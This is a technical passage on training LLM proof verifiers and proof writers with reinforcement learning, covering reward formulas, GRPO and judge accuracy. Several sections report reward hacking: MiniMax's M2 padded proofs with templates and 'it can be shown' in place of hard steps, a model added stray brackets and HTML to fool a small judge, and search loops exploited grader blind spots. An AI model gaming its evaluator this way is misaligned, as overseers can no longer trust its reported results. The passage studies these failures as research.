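The last method produces wrong proofs that look like reference solutions. In the final data, when DeepSeek-R1 filled in the hidden steps of USAMO solutions, 635 of the 715 proofs were wrong. Rewording produces mostly correct proofs in a model's own style. Using both methods makes style a poor guide to validity in the data, which is important for a verifier that will be used to train other models.

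For each combination, people checked a small sample of the unanimous verdicts in three rounds. Yang and colleagues discarded a combination if the checkers agreed with fewer than 75% of the verdicts in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. They kept 18 of the 30 combinations, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for grading everything by hand. The final set has 20,904 labelled proofs, including reference solutions, some students' work and deliberately empty answers.

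The filter removes hard cases in two ways. It excludes any proof on which the five verdicts differ, and any combination on which the models often agree with each other but disagree with people. The remaining proofs are easier to judge than those a proof writer will produce on hard problems. About two thirds of them are correct, whereas most rollouts on hard problems are incorrect.

The verifier is rewarded only for a correct verdict, so it can give bad reasons without penalty. Early in training, it tended to accept proofs in a few words, while a rejection needed a longer explanation. Standard GRPO divides the update for each response by its length, so each token in a short response has more influence on the update. Short acceptances therefore became more common, and the reasoning shrank to almost nothing while the reward stayed high. Giving every token equal weight had the opposite effect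 and produced endless repetition. Yang and colleagues used a weighted average of the two methods, with 60% of the weight on standard GRPO's. They also used another model to withhold the reward from garbled responses, because some of these reached the right verdict by luck.

They trained models of three sizes and tested them on their own set of 238 human-graded proofs and on the Open Proof Corpus and ProofBench. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

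| Model | Own test | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

Training improves accuracy, and the gains grow with the size of the model. But accuracy again makes the models look better than they are. Yang and colleagues also report the smallest model's results on the 97 invalid proofs in their own test, by type of error. Averaging these results gives a rejection rate of 44% before training and 57% after, so the trained model still accepted about 43% of the invalid proofs. If it were used to provide rewards on hard problems, where most attempts are invalid, it would mostly reward wrong proofs.

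When the researchers rewrote the test proofs in the style of a mathematics forum, the same model scored 58.2%, up from 56.7% before training. Accepting every proof would score 59% if the rewriting left the labels unchanged, but it may have changed some because forum posts leave out steps. Training also improved scores less on proofs rewritten in the style of textbooks (3.3 points) and research articles (2.5 points) than on the original proofs.

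A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can reach the right verdict and still make a false criticism, as one of their examples shows. Two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to spell SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player can always win. The proof relies on a trap, the pattern S, blank, blank, S, but doesn't properly justify its claim that the second player can always build one. The trained verifier correctly rejected the proof and identified this gap, but it also listed a missing definition of a trap as a flaw, although the proof does define it.

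The verifier then dismissed a correct step in the proof, which is that if the number of blank squares is odd, some blank square has either two blank neighbours or none. It labelled the odd number irrelevant, but if every blank square had exactly one blank neighbour, the blanks would form pairs and their number would be even. Yang and colleagues' reward gives this mixture of real and invented errors full marks, whereas it would earn half marks at best under Shao and colleagues' rules.

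### MiniMax's Verifier Expert

MiniMax first used other companies' models as judges because it considered its own too weak at checking proofs to provide a reliable reward. Those judges produced many graded proofs with written criticisms, which MiniMax then used to train its own verifier, the Verifier Expert. It merged the verifier's abilities into the final M3 model.

The Verifier Expert goes through the proof step by step, lists the errors and picks one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, errors, or fundamentally wrong. Its reward is

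R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict.

R_error measures how well the verifier's list of errors matches the known errors, and R_verdict measures whether its verdict matches the known one. MiniMax did not reward the verdict alone because a model could earn that reward from surface patterns. It also balanced the four verdicts in the training data so that the verifier couldn't do well by favouring the common ones.

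Under this reward, a verifier that invents every error it reports but gets the verdict right can still earn 0.3, whereas DeepSeek's reward, which multiplies its component scores, would give it nothing. But the verifier loses reward for missing a known error, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't penalise. The weakness is that a verifier gets no credit for finding a real error missing from the list of known errors, and may lose reward for it.

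The lists of known errors and the verdicts come from whichever judge gave the proof its lowest score. MiniMax chose this standard so that the verifier would match the original reward, but if that judge rejected a valid proof for an imaginary error, the verifier is rewarded for rejecting the proof and reporting the same error. MiniMax gives no accuracy figures for the Verifier Expert, so its published results don't show whether the 0.7 and 0.3 weighting works better than DeepSeek's multiplied reward.

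*LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 prose proofs. The developer needs Lean only to prepare the data, and the finished verifier reads ordinary language. Using Lean's labels should reduce the risk of copying another model's blind spots. But the paper doesn't compare its verifier with one trained on the same proofs with a model's labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

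### When a trained verifier is worth the cost

An existing model with good instructions can rival a trained verifier. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge at NVIDIA, but stricter instructions alone had worked about as well. Yang and colleagues' best verifier scored 81.3% on the Open Proof Corpus, slightly below o3's 83.1%.

*QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open research problems, used GPT-5.5 as its verifier without special training. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. This is an impressive result for a verifier that required no labels, but the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of around 15% among accepted proofs, and nobody checked how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

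The best evidence in favour of training comes from Kong and colleagues. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired with the experts' suggestions. On the 94 held-out proofs, the results were:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% |
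| 35-billion-parameter model, before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| The same model, after training | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| After training, accepting only if eight readings agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Training improved both columns, so it did more than make the model stricter. The repaired proofs helped with this. Before Kong and colleagues added them, the training data contained mostly invalid proofs, and the verifier accepted only 57% of valid ones.

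The trained model beats GPT-5.5 mostly by accepting more valid proofs. On the full set of 888, 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejects came from being stricter than the experts, for example about conventional omissions. The trained model had seen what these experts let pass. It may also have seen other proofs of the same problems, because Kong and colleagues held out individual proofs rather than whole problems. Even with eight readings, it accepted 15% of the invalid proofs. At that rate, if only 5% of attempts were valid, about 78% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. The test proofs were unusually hard to judge, so the share of accepted proofs that are wrong should be lower in an ordinary training run.

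The labels are expensive. Yang and colleagues' annotators needed about 90 hours for 864 contest proofs, each read by at least two people. At that pace, 2,000 proofs would take roughly 210 hours, and marking every error in university-level proofs would take longer. The verifier may also need new labels as the proof-writing model's errors change. But a training run of 200 batches the size of QED-Nano's needs about 200,000 grades, and several times that if each proof is graded several times. At that volume, a small verifier on the developer's own machines can save a lot of money and time.

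A developer should therefore start with the best existing judge it can afford and measure how often that judge accepts incorrect proofs in the developer's own rollouts. If this is rare enough and the run is short, there is little reason to train a verifier. Training one becomes worthwhile when the existing judge is too slow or expensive for the whole run, has no reference solutions or grading schemes to guide it, or keeps missing errors that experts can label. The training labels have to cover those errors. If the labels come from the same judge, the developer can expect at most a cheaper copy of that judge.

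## Training the proof writer on the grades

After choosing a judge, a developer can train the proof writer on the judge's grades. How much each grade changes the proof writer depends on the training algorithm's formula.

### From grades to updates

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gives each rollout a number called its advantage. If r₁, r₂, … are the grades of the rollouts on one problem, the advantage of rollout i is

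Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the average grade and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the grades are spread. The sign of the advantage decides whether the rollout becomes more or less probable, and its size decides how strong the push is.

Suppose four proofs deserve grades of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Then the mean is m = 0.375 and the standard deviation is s ≈ 0.415. The table shows the advantages when the judge grades all four correctly, and when it wrongly gives the first proof a 1.

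| Proof | Correct grade | Advantage | Grade with one false accept | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (invalid) | 0 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second (invalid) | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Third (half right) | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Fourth (valid) | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 0.90 |

One false accept changes all four advantages. The invalid first proof now gets the same advantage as the valid one. The third proof's advantage falls from 0.30 to −0.30, so training discourages it even though the judge graded it correctly.

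Dividing by s exaggerates small differences when the grades are close together. Grades of 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The first proof's grade is only 0.02 above the mean, but its advantage is larger than that of the valid proof in the table. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) leave out the division when training SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters. Without it, the first proof's advantage would be 0.02.

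Developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts to save computing time. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the proofs. The algorithm therefore compares each token's probability under the new and old models, and stops moving it further once the ratio leaves a set range. Li and colleagues use a variant called GSPO, which averages this ratio over the whole response, and they limit the average to between 0.999 and 1.001. An average ratio of 1.001 per token still makes a 10,000-token proof about 22,000 times as probable.

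Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Neither Li and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues use this penalty, so their models are freer to learn from the grades, including incorrect ones.

### When all the grades are the same

If every rollout on a problem gets the same grade, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem and the compute used to write and grade the proofs is wasted.

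The simplest remedy is to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Qu and colleagues had their starting model attempt each problem 128 times and used GPT-OSS-20B to grade the attempts. They removed the problems the model solved in at least 70% of attempts and those it never solved. Most of the remaining problems were hard for the model but solvable.

Sampling more rollouts per problem also makes it less likely that all of them fail. If 10% of attempts succeed, all the rollouts fail about 66% of the time with 4 rollouts and about 19% with 16. Qu and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per problem and chose 16, which left only 2–3% of their problems without a success.

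MiniMax removed problems that were too easy for its earlier M2.7 model. It balanced the rest by branch of mathematics and solving technique, so that a few common tricks didn't dominate training.

Removing the problems that a model never solves is efficient, but those problems could extend its abilities the most. The filter also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge accepts 1% of invalid proofs, it has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of 128 attempts at a problem that the model can't solve. The problem then stays in the training set, and every reward for it goes to an invalid proof.

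During training, MiniMax discards groups of rollouts whose grades have low variance, which removes near-ties like the one between 0.52 and 0.50. (MiniMax uses the CISPO algorithm instead of GRPO, but noise in close grades causes problems there too.) The filter doesn't remove large grading errors. In the table of four proofs, the standard deviation is 0.415 with or without the false accept, so the filter would treat both cases the same.

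### Hints for unsolved problems

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can still train on it by giving the model part of the solution. If some rollouts then succeed and others fail, their grades differ and the model can learn from them. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, by Mahdavi and colleagues, describes POPE, ADHint and HiLL as methods that add hints to rollouts in this way.

Their own method, SPLICE, uses hints earlier, to prepare examples for supervised fine-tuning. A 30-billion-parameter model works on a problem while Gemini 2.5 Pro compares its progress with a reference solution. When the model gets stuck, SPLICE deletes everything after the last useful paragraph, adds a hint and lets the model continue. The hints have five levels, ranging from only naming the next goal to carrying out the step on which the model is stuck. The level goes up when the model stalls and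 down when it makes progress.

In early trials the model often ignored the hints, so SPLICE rewrites them in the model's own style. For 200 tokens after a hint, it also prevents the model from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "But", which the model tended to use to dismiss hints.

The procedure produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, and 1,362 of these solutions contained at least one hint. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the edited solutions averaged 1.15 points out of 7 on olympiad proofs, compared with 0.97 when trained on unedited ones.

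SPLICE does the checking outside reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly fix the problem of equal grades. But Mahdavi and colleagues point out that graded rewards require a model that already succeeds occasionally, and fine-tuning on hinted solutions is one way to get such a model.

### How QED-Nano learned

Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano in two main stages, first by imitation and then with graded rewards. They began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that had already learned to reason at length.

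Their roughly 5,000 problems came from two public collections of olympiad material. They removed problems with images, routine exercises and problems whose statements gave away the answer. GPT-5-Nano then flagged doubtful problem statements and reference proofs with large gaps, which they also removed. To avoid training on the test questions, they excluded all 2025 competitions and any problem whose text closely matched a benchmark problem.

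For the imitation stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 7,500 proofs of about 4,300 of these problems. Qu and colleagues initially kept the incorrect proofs, since these might still show the model how to write a proof. They then tried a set of 4,300 correct proofs, one for each problem. This set gave better results on IMO-ProofBench, and they started the reinforcement learning from a model trained on it. The two sets differed in both the correctness of the proofs and the number per problem, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

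Imitation caused a serious side effect, which Qu and colleagues call length explosion. No training example was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the fine-tuned model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its proof was going wrong. Qu and colleagues think the model had copied the outward form of long proofs without the reasoning, so it repeated itself or digressed until it reached its length limit.

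This interfered with the next stage, which limited each rollout to 50,000 tokens. The original model finished 95% of its responses within that limit, but after imitation, about 60% of rollouts exceeded it early in training.

Suppose that 10 of 16 rollouts are cut off and score 0, while the other six score 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average over all 16 is 0.75, so training encourages the proofs worth 1 point because they are above average. If only the six finished proofs were averaged, the result would be 2 and training would discourage those same proofs. When many rollouts are cut off, the model therefore learns partly to finish, and learns less about what makes a proof valid.

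The imitation-trained model's outputs became shorter during reinforcement learning. When Qu and colleagues applied graded rewards directly to the original model, its outputs grew longer. They expect that the model would have improved faster and further if it had been less wordy after imitation, but they left this for later work.

### Summarise and continue

A hard problem may need more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Raising the limit makes training noisier, because a single grade then has to guide an even longer text. Qu and colleagues instead used a scheme called Reasoning Cache, which splits the work into turns:

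1. The proof writer works on the problem within the usual limit.
2. A model condenses its progress into a short summary.
3. The proof writer receives the problem and the summary, and continues from there.

Training used three turns and rewarded the proof writer for its work in each. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, which did not change during training, wrote the summaries because this was faster, but QED-Nano writes its own summaries at test time.

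When Qu and colleagues allowed only one turn after training, models trained with and without the scheme performed about equally well. With more turns, the model trained with the scheme did better at every turn, and its lead was largest in the first three. This suggests that the scheme mainly taught the model to use a summary and did little to improve the proofs it writes in a single turn.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

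DeepSeekMath-V2 is also meant to check and revise its own work. When Shao and colleagues first asked the proof writer to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward.

The proof writer produces a proof Y, then an analysis Z that ends with its own grade s′. The verifier gives the proof a grade s. R_format and R_meta work as they do in the verifier's own reward, except that R_meta now applies to Z. The proof writer's reward is

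R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

If the format is right and the meta-verification score is a perfect 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Model grades itself 0 | Model grades itself 0.5 | Model grades itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model grades it 0 and nothing if the model claims it is correct. The full reward requires a valid proof and an accurate assessment. Shao and colleagues say that a good strategy under this reward is to find and fix as many errors as possible before the final response.

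The weights also affect what the model should do when it is unsure. Suppose its proof is valid with probability p and otherwise worthless. Claiming that the proof is valid earns p on average, and grading it 0 earns 0.24 + 0.52p. Claiming validity therefore earns more only if p is more than one half.

It matters that the proof has the larger weight. A deliberately worthless proof, correctly graded 0, earns 0.24, which is less than a serious attempt graded 0 earns on average. With the weights reversed, the serious attempt would earn 0.76 − 0.52p and the worthless one 0.76, so the model could do better on hard problems by deliberately writing wrong proofs.

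Self-assessment also makes rewards differ between rollouts when every proof fails. If four proofs all score 0, and two come with accurate assessments and two with false claims of success, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model can learn to assess itself on a problem it can't yet solve. However, the positive advantage applies to every token in the response, so the faulty proofs that came with accurate assessments become more likely too.

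The arrangement also depends on the verifier being right. If the verifier misses an error and gives the proof a score of 1, a model that finds the error and grades itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, but it would earn 1 by saying that the proof is correct. The model therefore learns to match the verifier's judgment in its self-assessments, including the verifier's mistakes.

### Answer rewards before proof rewards

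SU-01 learned from both answer checks and proof grades. Li and colleagues started with a model already trained on science and mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 338,000 examples written by a DeepSeek model. The examples were at most 8,192 tokens long and included solutions, checks of solutions and repairs of faulty solutions.

They also watched for overlong outputs, which had been a problem with QED-Nano. In preliminary tests with other data, 7–8% of outputs hit the length limit when the examples were presented in random order. Starting each pass with the examples that were least predictable for the original model reduced that share to almost zero.

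Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 steps. The first 96 used only problems with checkable answers. A program compared the text of each answer with the known one, a second program tested whether the two expressions were equivalent, and GPT-OSS-120B examined the remaining cases. For the last 104 steps, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each complete solution 0 or 1. These steps also included the mathematics problems with known answers, so a solution that reached the correct answer by a bad argument could now receive 0, although it would have been rewarded in the first 96 steps.

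One reason to train on answer checks first is that they take less compute and are harder to exploit than proof grades. It may also make the later proof grades more trustworthy, because more of the attempts being graded would be valid. If a judge accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones (invented numbers), about 32% of the proofs it accepts are valid when 5% of attempts are valid. That figure rises to about 69% when 20% of attempts are valid. However, Li and colleagues did not compare their order with a mixture of the two rewards or with using proof grades from the start.

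In the proof stage, Li and colleagues also reuse some successful proofs of hard problems. When exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, they store that proof and later include it among new attempts at the same problem. These replays make up a quarter of the batch, not counting repair tasks. A problem leaves the store once at least four of eight new attempts succeed.

Replay gives a rare valid proof more than one chance to influence the model. But if only one of eight attempts passes, the judge may have accepted a bad proof on a problem the model can't solve, and replay could then reward that proof repeatedly. Li and colleagues acknowledge the judge's errors, but consider a lone success safer to replay here than under answer checking because the judge has read the whole argument. It is safer, but may not be safe enough on the hardest problems.

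The repair tasks come from problems on which fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. The model receives the problem and one of its failed proofs, and is told to find the errors and write a complete solution. These tasks make up a fifth of the training prompts. Failed repairs don't become new repair tasks, so training doesn't keep returning to proofs the model can't fix.

### Credit for individual lemmas

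GRPO gives every token in a proof the same advantage, even the tokens of a useful lemma in a proof that later fails. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*, tried to give credit more precisely. Their system, Intern-S1-MO, works in rounds. In each round, a model reasons about the problem and summarises its progress as a list of lemmas. A verifier checks each lemma several times, and the system carries the lemmas into the next round with scores showing how often they passed.

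For training, Gao and colleagues combine several attempts at the same problem into a graph showing which lemmas led to which. The value of a lemma is the average value of the lemmas that follow directly from it, so values spread backwards from the final results.

Suppose lemma A led to lemma B in one attempt, which ended in an accepted proof, and to lemma C in another, which failed. Then B has a value of 1, C has a value of 0, and A has a value of 0.5.

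The value V of a round is the highest value among its lemmas. The advantage for round t is

Aₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

where rₜ is any immediate reward and γ reduces the weight of later progress. If rₜ = 0 and γ = 1, the step from A to B has an advantage of 0.5, and the step from A to C has an advantage of −0.5. The aim is to discourage the wrong turn without discouraging the work that produced A. If a round produces no new lemmas, the update ignores it.

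This gives the model more detailed feedback than one grade per proof, but it requires more checking and a way to recognise the same lemma in different attempts. If the verifier mistakenly accepts an invalid final proof, the lemmas that led to it also gain value. If no attempt succeeds, no credit passes back through the graph to any lemma.

Gao and colleagues check each final solution four times and convert the number of passes into a reward. They calculate the probability that the solution is better than one that failed all four checks, starting from the assumption that every level of quality is equally likely. Their formula gives these values:

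| Checks passed | Probability of being better | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 5.5 |

The paper defines the reward as the probability but gives a reward of about 5.5 for four passes. A probability can't exceed 1, and 5.5 matches the last column, so the system probably uses the logarithm. This matters because Gao and colleagues want to avoid giving much reward for a lucky pass. A solution that passes one check gets more than half of the increase in reward between no passes and four if the reward is the probability, but less than a quarter if it is the logarithm.

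### The cost of judging

Grading can take a large share of the computing power. Li and colleagues used 64 GPUs (the chips that run these models) for reinforcement learning and ran DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge on 32. They don't say whether the 32 were part of the 64. The proof stage alone needed about 106,000 grades, from 104 steps with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem.

MiniMax normally makes three judge calls per proof and says its grading system noticeably slows training. The calls run in parallel, and the reward is the lowest of the three scores, so the system has to wait for the slowest judge. Running the calls one after another would let it stop at the first 0, which would save computing power on bad proofs but take longer on good ones.

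QED-Nano's training used seven machines to sample proofs and four to update the model, not counting any used for the judge. Qu and colleagues ran sampling and training at the same time, and a slow judge would delay both. Because the two overlapped, a proof could come from a version of the model up to five updates behind the current one.

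## How training exploits the judge

Training makes proofs that score well more common, including flawed proofs that the judge wrongly accepts. Its false accept rate can therefore rise quickly, even if the judge did well on a fixed set of test proofs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge accepts 60% of the invalid proofs written in one particular style and 1% of all other invalid proofs. If 3% of the invalid proofs in the developer's test have that style, the judge accepts about 2.8% of invalid proofs overall and looks very good. But each time the judge accepts an invalid proof in that style during training, the style becomes a little more common. If each update raises the odds of the style by 10%, half of the invalid proofs will have it after 37 updates, and the judge will accept about 30% of invalid proofs. For comparison, SU-01's proof stage ran for 104 steps.

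Training can also reinforce a habit of style more often than a mathematical idea, because the habit applies to more problems. A heading that makes an argument look complete can raise the score slightly on every problem in the batch. Sorting numbers by their odd parts helps with only a few divisibility problems, so training reinforces it only when one of those comes up.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model was trained on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. A judge with only 1.5 billion parameters scored the model's solutions from 1 to 5. The judge's prompt included the correct answer, so it had to do little more than compare answers. The scores still rose sharply, while the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had started adding surplus brackets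 and new HTML tags to its solutions, which led the judge to score them higher. A stronger judge would probably ignore stray brackets, but few developers would think to test a judge for them.

### MiniMax's M2 model

MiniMax found that its M2 model had exploited its judge by learning to write in a style that the judge scored highly. A single judge with a grading scheme scored M2's proofs, and the training scores kept rising, which at first looked like progress.

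| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 from an independent scorer | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

The model's reasoning before each proof also grew longer. Templates such as numbered "Step" headings and "Verification" sections came to appear in 70–80% of the proofs.

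The first row gives the share of all sampled proofs that were bad but scored well, although MiniMax calls it a false-positive rate. The false accept rate would be higher, because it divides by the invalid proofs alone. Finding the share of high grades that went to bad proofs would also require knowing how many high grades there were. If 10% of the proofs had high grades at the start and 28% at the end, about 29% of those grades would have been wrong both times. Assuming the independent scorer was right, M2 did produce more bad proofs that scored well, but the figure doesn't show whether high grades became less reliable.

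The reliability of the 8.0% figure depends on that scorer. MiniMax calls it an "independent oracle scorer" but doesn't explain whether it was a model, several models or people, what materials it had, or how often it made mistakes. If it was another language model, it may have missed some of the same errors as the training judge, in which case the real share would be higher. The definition also leaves out milder disagreements, such as a proof that received 0.9 in training and 0.5 from the scorer.

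MiniMax thinks the proofs grew longer because a long proof mentions more items in the grading scheme and looks more thorough. The headings imitated the layout of reference solutions and grading schemes. The worst mathematical flaw was writing "it can be shown" or "after simplification" in place of the hard step. People spot this easily, but the single judge sometimes gave such proofs very high grades.

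Proof B, the solution to the divisibility problem that never counts the odd parts, could benefit from all of these habits. In M2's later style, it might have the heading "Step 2: Counting the odd parts", followed by "It can be shown that two of the chosen numbers have the same odd part". It might then end with a "Verification" section that checks n = 3. The proof would still lack the count, but it would mention everything in the scheme, and a careless judge could raise its score from 5 to 7.

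Some of the changes in M2's writing may have been harmless. If the first good proofs happened to open with "We are given", the phrase would spread even if it had no effect on the judge's grades. Hard problems can also need longer proofs. MiniMax concludes that M2 wasn't getting better at mathematics. That may be true, but the company hasn't published the independent scorer's average grades over time, which would be the obvious evidence.

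MiniMax describes the exploitation as a slow drift in how the model wrote, which a test on fixed proofs can't fully reveal. In response, it built a stricter reward for M3.

### An experiment with Lean as the referee

MiniMax could only compare one grader with another. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) worked with formal proofs, so they could use Lean to check which grades were wrong.

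To speed up training, they trained models to predict Lean's verdicts, because Lean took about 420 seconds to check a batch of 1,024 proofs, or 40% of the time for a training step. Lean and the predictor started on each batch together. When the predictor finished, the reward used the verdicts Lean had returned by then and predictions for the remaining proofs. With the best predictor, this took about 90 seconds, and Lean supplied about 43% of the verdicts.

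They tried three predictors:

- ModernBERT, a model with 395 million parameters, classifies a proof as valid or invalid.
- A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters does the same by answering "true" or "false".
- A two-stage predictor passes the proofs that the Qwen3 model accepts to another model, which writes out the goals and error messages it expects from Lean. Both models must accept the proof.

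Milikic and colleagues later used Lean to check all the proofs from three points in each training run. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each predictor accepted. The last column shows how many miniF2F problems the model solved in one attempt after about 170 training steps, with the proofs checked in Lean.

| Source of reward | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
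| Lean only | – | – | – | 62.4% |
| Lean and two-stage predictor | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Lean and Qwen3 classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The model solved 53.8% of the problems before this training, so training with ModernBERT made it worse, even though Lean supplied roughly a third of the verdicts in that run.

The Qwen3 classifier is a more useful warning than ModernBERT, which was a poor predictor from the start. On a benchmark of 68,932 proofs by other models, the classifier was right 83% of the time and the two-stage predictor 88%. By step 250, accuracy on proofs from their own training runs was 60% for the classifier and 82% for the two-stage predictor. A developer who had seen only the benchmark might well have chosen the classifier because it was simpler.

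A rising false accept rate doesn't prove exploitation by itself, because a model that improves may make subtler mistakes. That could explain part of the two-stage predictor's increase, but it is a poor explanation for ModernBERT's. At step 25, ModernBERT's figures imply that at least half of the proofs were valid. By step 125, it accepted nearly every proof, so its accuracy of 29% must have been close to the share that were valid. The model was therefore getting worse at proving theorems while ModernBERT accepted more of its proofs. Milikic and colleagues call this consistent with reward hacking, but they don't describe the exploits, and each of the two weaker predictors had only one run.

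The two-stage predictor gave a more encouraging result. It accepted over a quarter of the invalid proofs by step 125, but the model ended up about as good as with Lean alone, and a second run gave nearly the same result. One likely reason is that the problems were fairly easy for the model. In a separate set of its proofs, 64% were valid, and the predictor accepted 85% of those. At those rates, even if the predictor also accepted 28.9% of the invalid proofs, about 84% of the accepted proofs would be valid. If only 5% of the attempts were valid, as on hard olympiad problems, about 13% of the proofs accepted by the same predictor would be valid.

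The exact percentages don't carry over to proofs in prose. A judge that reasons through a proof with a grading scheme should be harder to fool than a small classifier, but prose also gives a model more ways to make a bad argument look convincing. In these runs, Lean supplied some of the verdicts and a penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point, two safeguards that many runs on prose lack. When Milikic and colleagues used the two-stage predictor without Lean, the model solved only 59.0% of the miniF2F problems. With prose too, judges with similar scores on a fixed test can probably differ greatly once a model trains against them.

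### QED-Nano's human review

Qu and colleagues looked for reward hacking in QED-Nano and found no clear evidence of it. An experienced evaluator from their team read proofs of 14 problems, eight from IMO-ProofBench and all six from IMO 2025. The sample included proofs QED-Nano wrote in one pass and proofs it wrote with a scaffold, a program that has the model check and revise many attempts. The evaluator compared their own judgments of the proofs with Gemini 3 Pro's grades.

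Gemini's scores mostly agreed with the evaluator's, and where they differed, Gemini's were usually slightly higher. For example, Gemini gave 6 points to a proof about polynomials that had missed some valid solutions, and the evaluator gave it 4.

The one large disagreement was over Problem 2 of IMO 2025, a geometry problem, where Gemini gave the scaffold's proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof is a long calculation that uses D first for a point and then for the constant γ² + Δ², and later treats D² as equal to that constant. One of its formulas is also wrong, and it covers a major gap with the words "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that".

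Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations on the same problem. That is reasonable evidence that the approach didn't come from QED-Nano's training. But reward hacking doesn't require intent, and M2 also tended to assert the hard algebra.

A bigger limitation is that the review doesn't compare the evaluator's grades with those of GPT-OSS-20B, which, rather than Gemini, was the judge in training. If QED-Nano had learned tricks that fool GPT-OSS-20B but not Gemini, Gemini and the evaluator would still have agreed, because both would have given those proofs low grades. The review is therefore better evidence that Gemini's benchmark grades are roughly right than that QED-Nano never exploited its training judge.

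The sample of 28 proofs is also small. If 8% of QED-Nano's proofs were bad but graded highly, as at the end of M2's training, the sample would contain about two such proofs, with a 10% chance of none. The review found one. The evaluator also wasn't fully independent of the grader, and trusted Gemini's grade for one long geometry proof.

### Accepted wrong proofs without training

Even without training, a model can arrive at wrong proofs that a judge accepts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this inference-stage reward hacking. The model adapts its text to feedback while its parameters stay fixed.

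*Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes how a search for proofs can exploit its grader. One copy of a model writes a proof, another copy grades it and lists the faults, and the first copy revises it. Suppose the proof contains five errors and the grader can recognise only three. After a few rounds, those three are gone and the grader finds no more faults, but the proof is still wrong. The paper calls this a cognitive well.

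A pipeline by Huang and Yang (2025) stops when its grader has approved a proof five times in a row. When Luong and colleagues ran it on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, it accepted a proof for 28 of them. The benchmark's grader, which had reference solutions, judged most of these proofs completely wrong.

Repeated attempts weaken the five-approval requirement, because the pipeline could make up to 100 runs per problem and stopped at the first success. If each check has a 30% chance of passing a given wrong proof, all five pass it about once in 400 tries. Over 100 independent runs with one try each, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 22%. Each run could also revise and recheck its proof up to 30 times, which would raise that chance further.

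The paper's own single-run test produced correct proofs for 14 problems, one false accept, and no accepted proof for the other 15. The test used ProofAutoGrader to check correctness, so there may have been other false accepts that the grader missed. The single run had 15 acceptances rather than 28, as one would expect if many of the 28 came from repeated tries.

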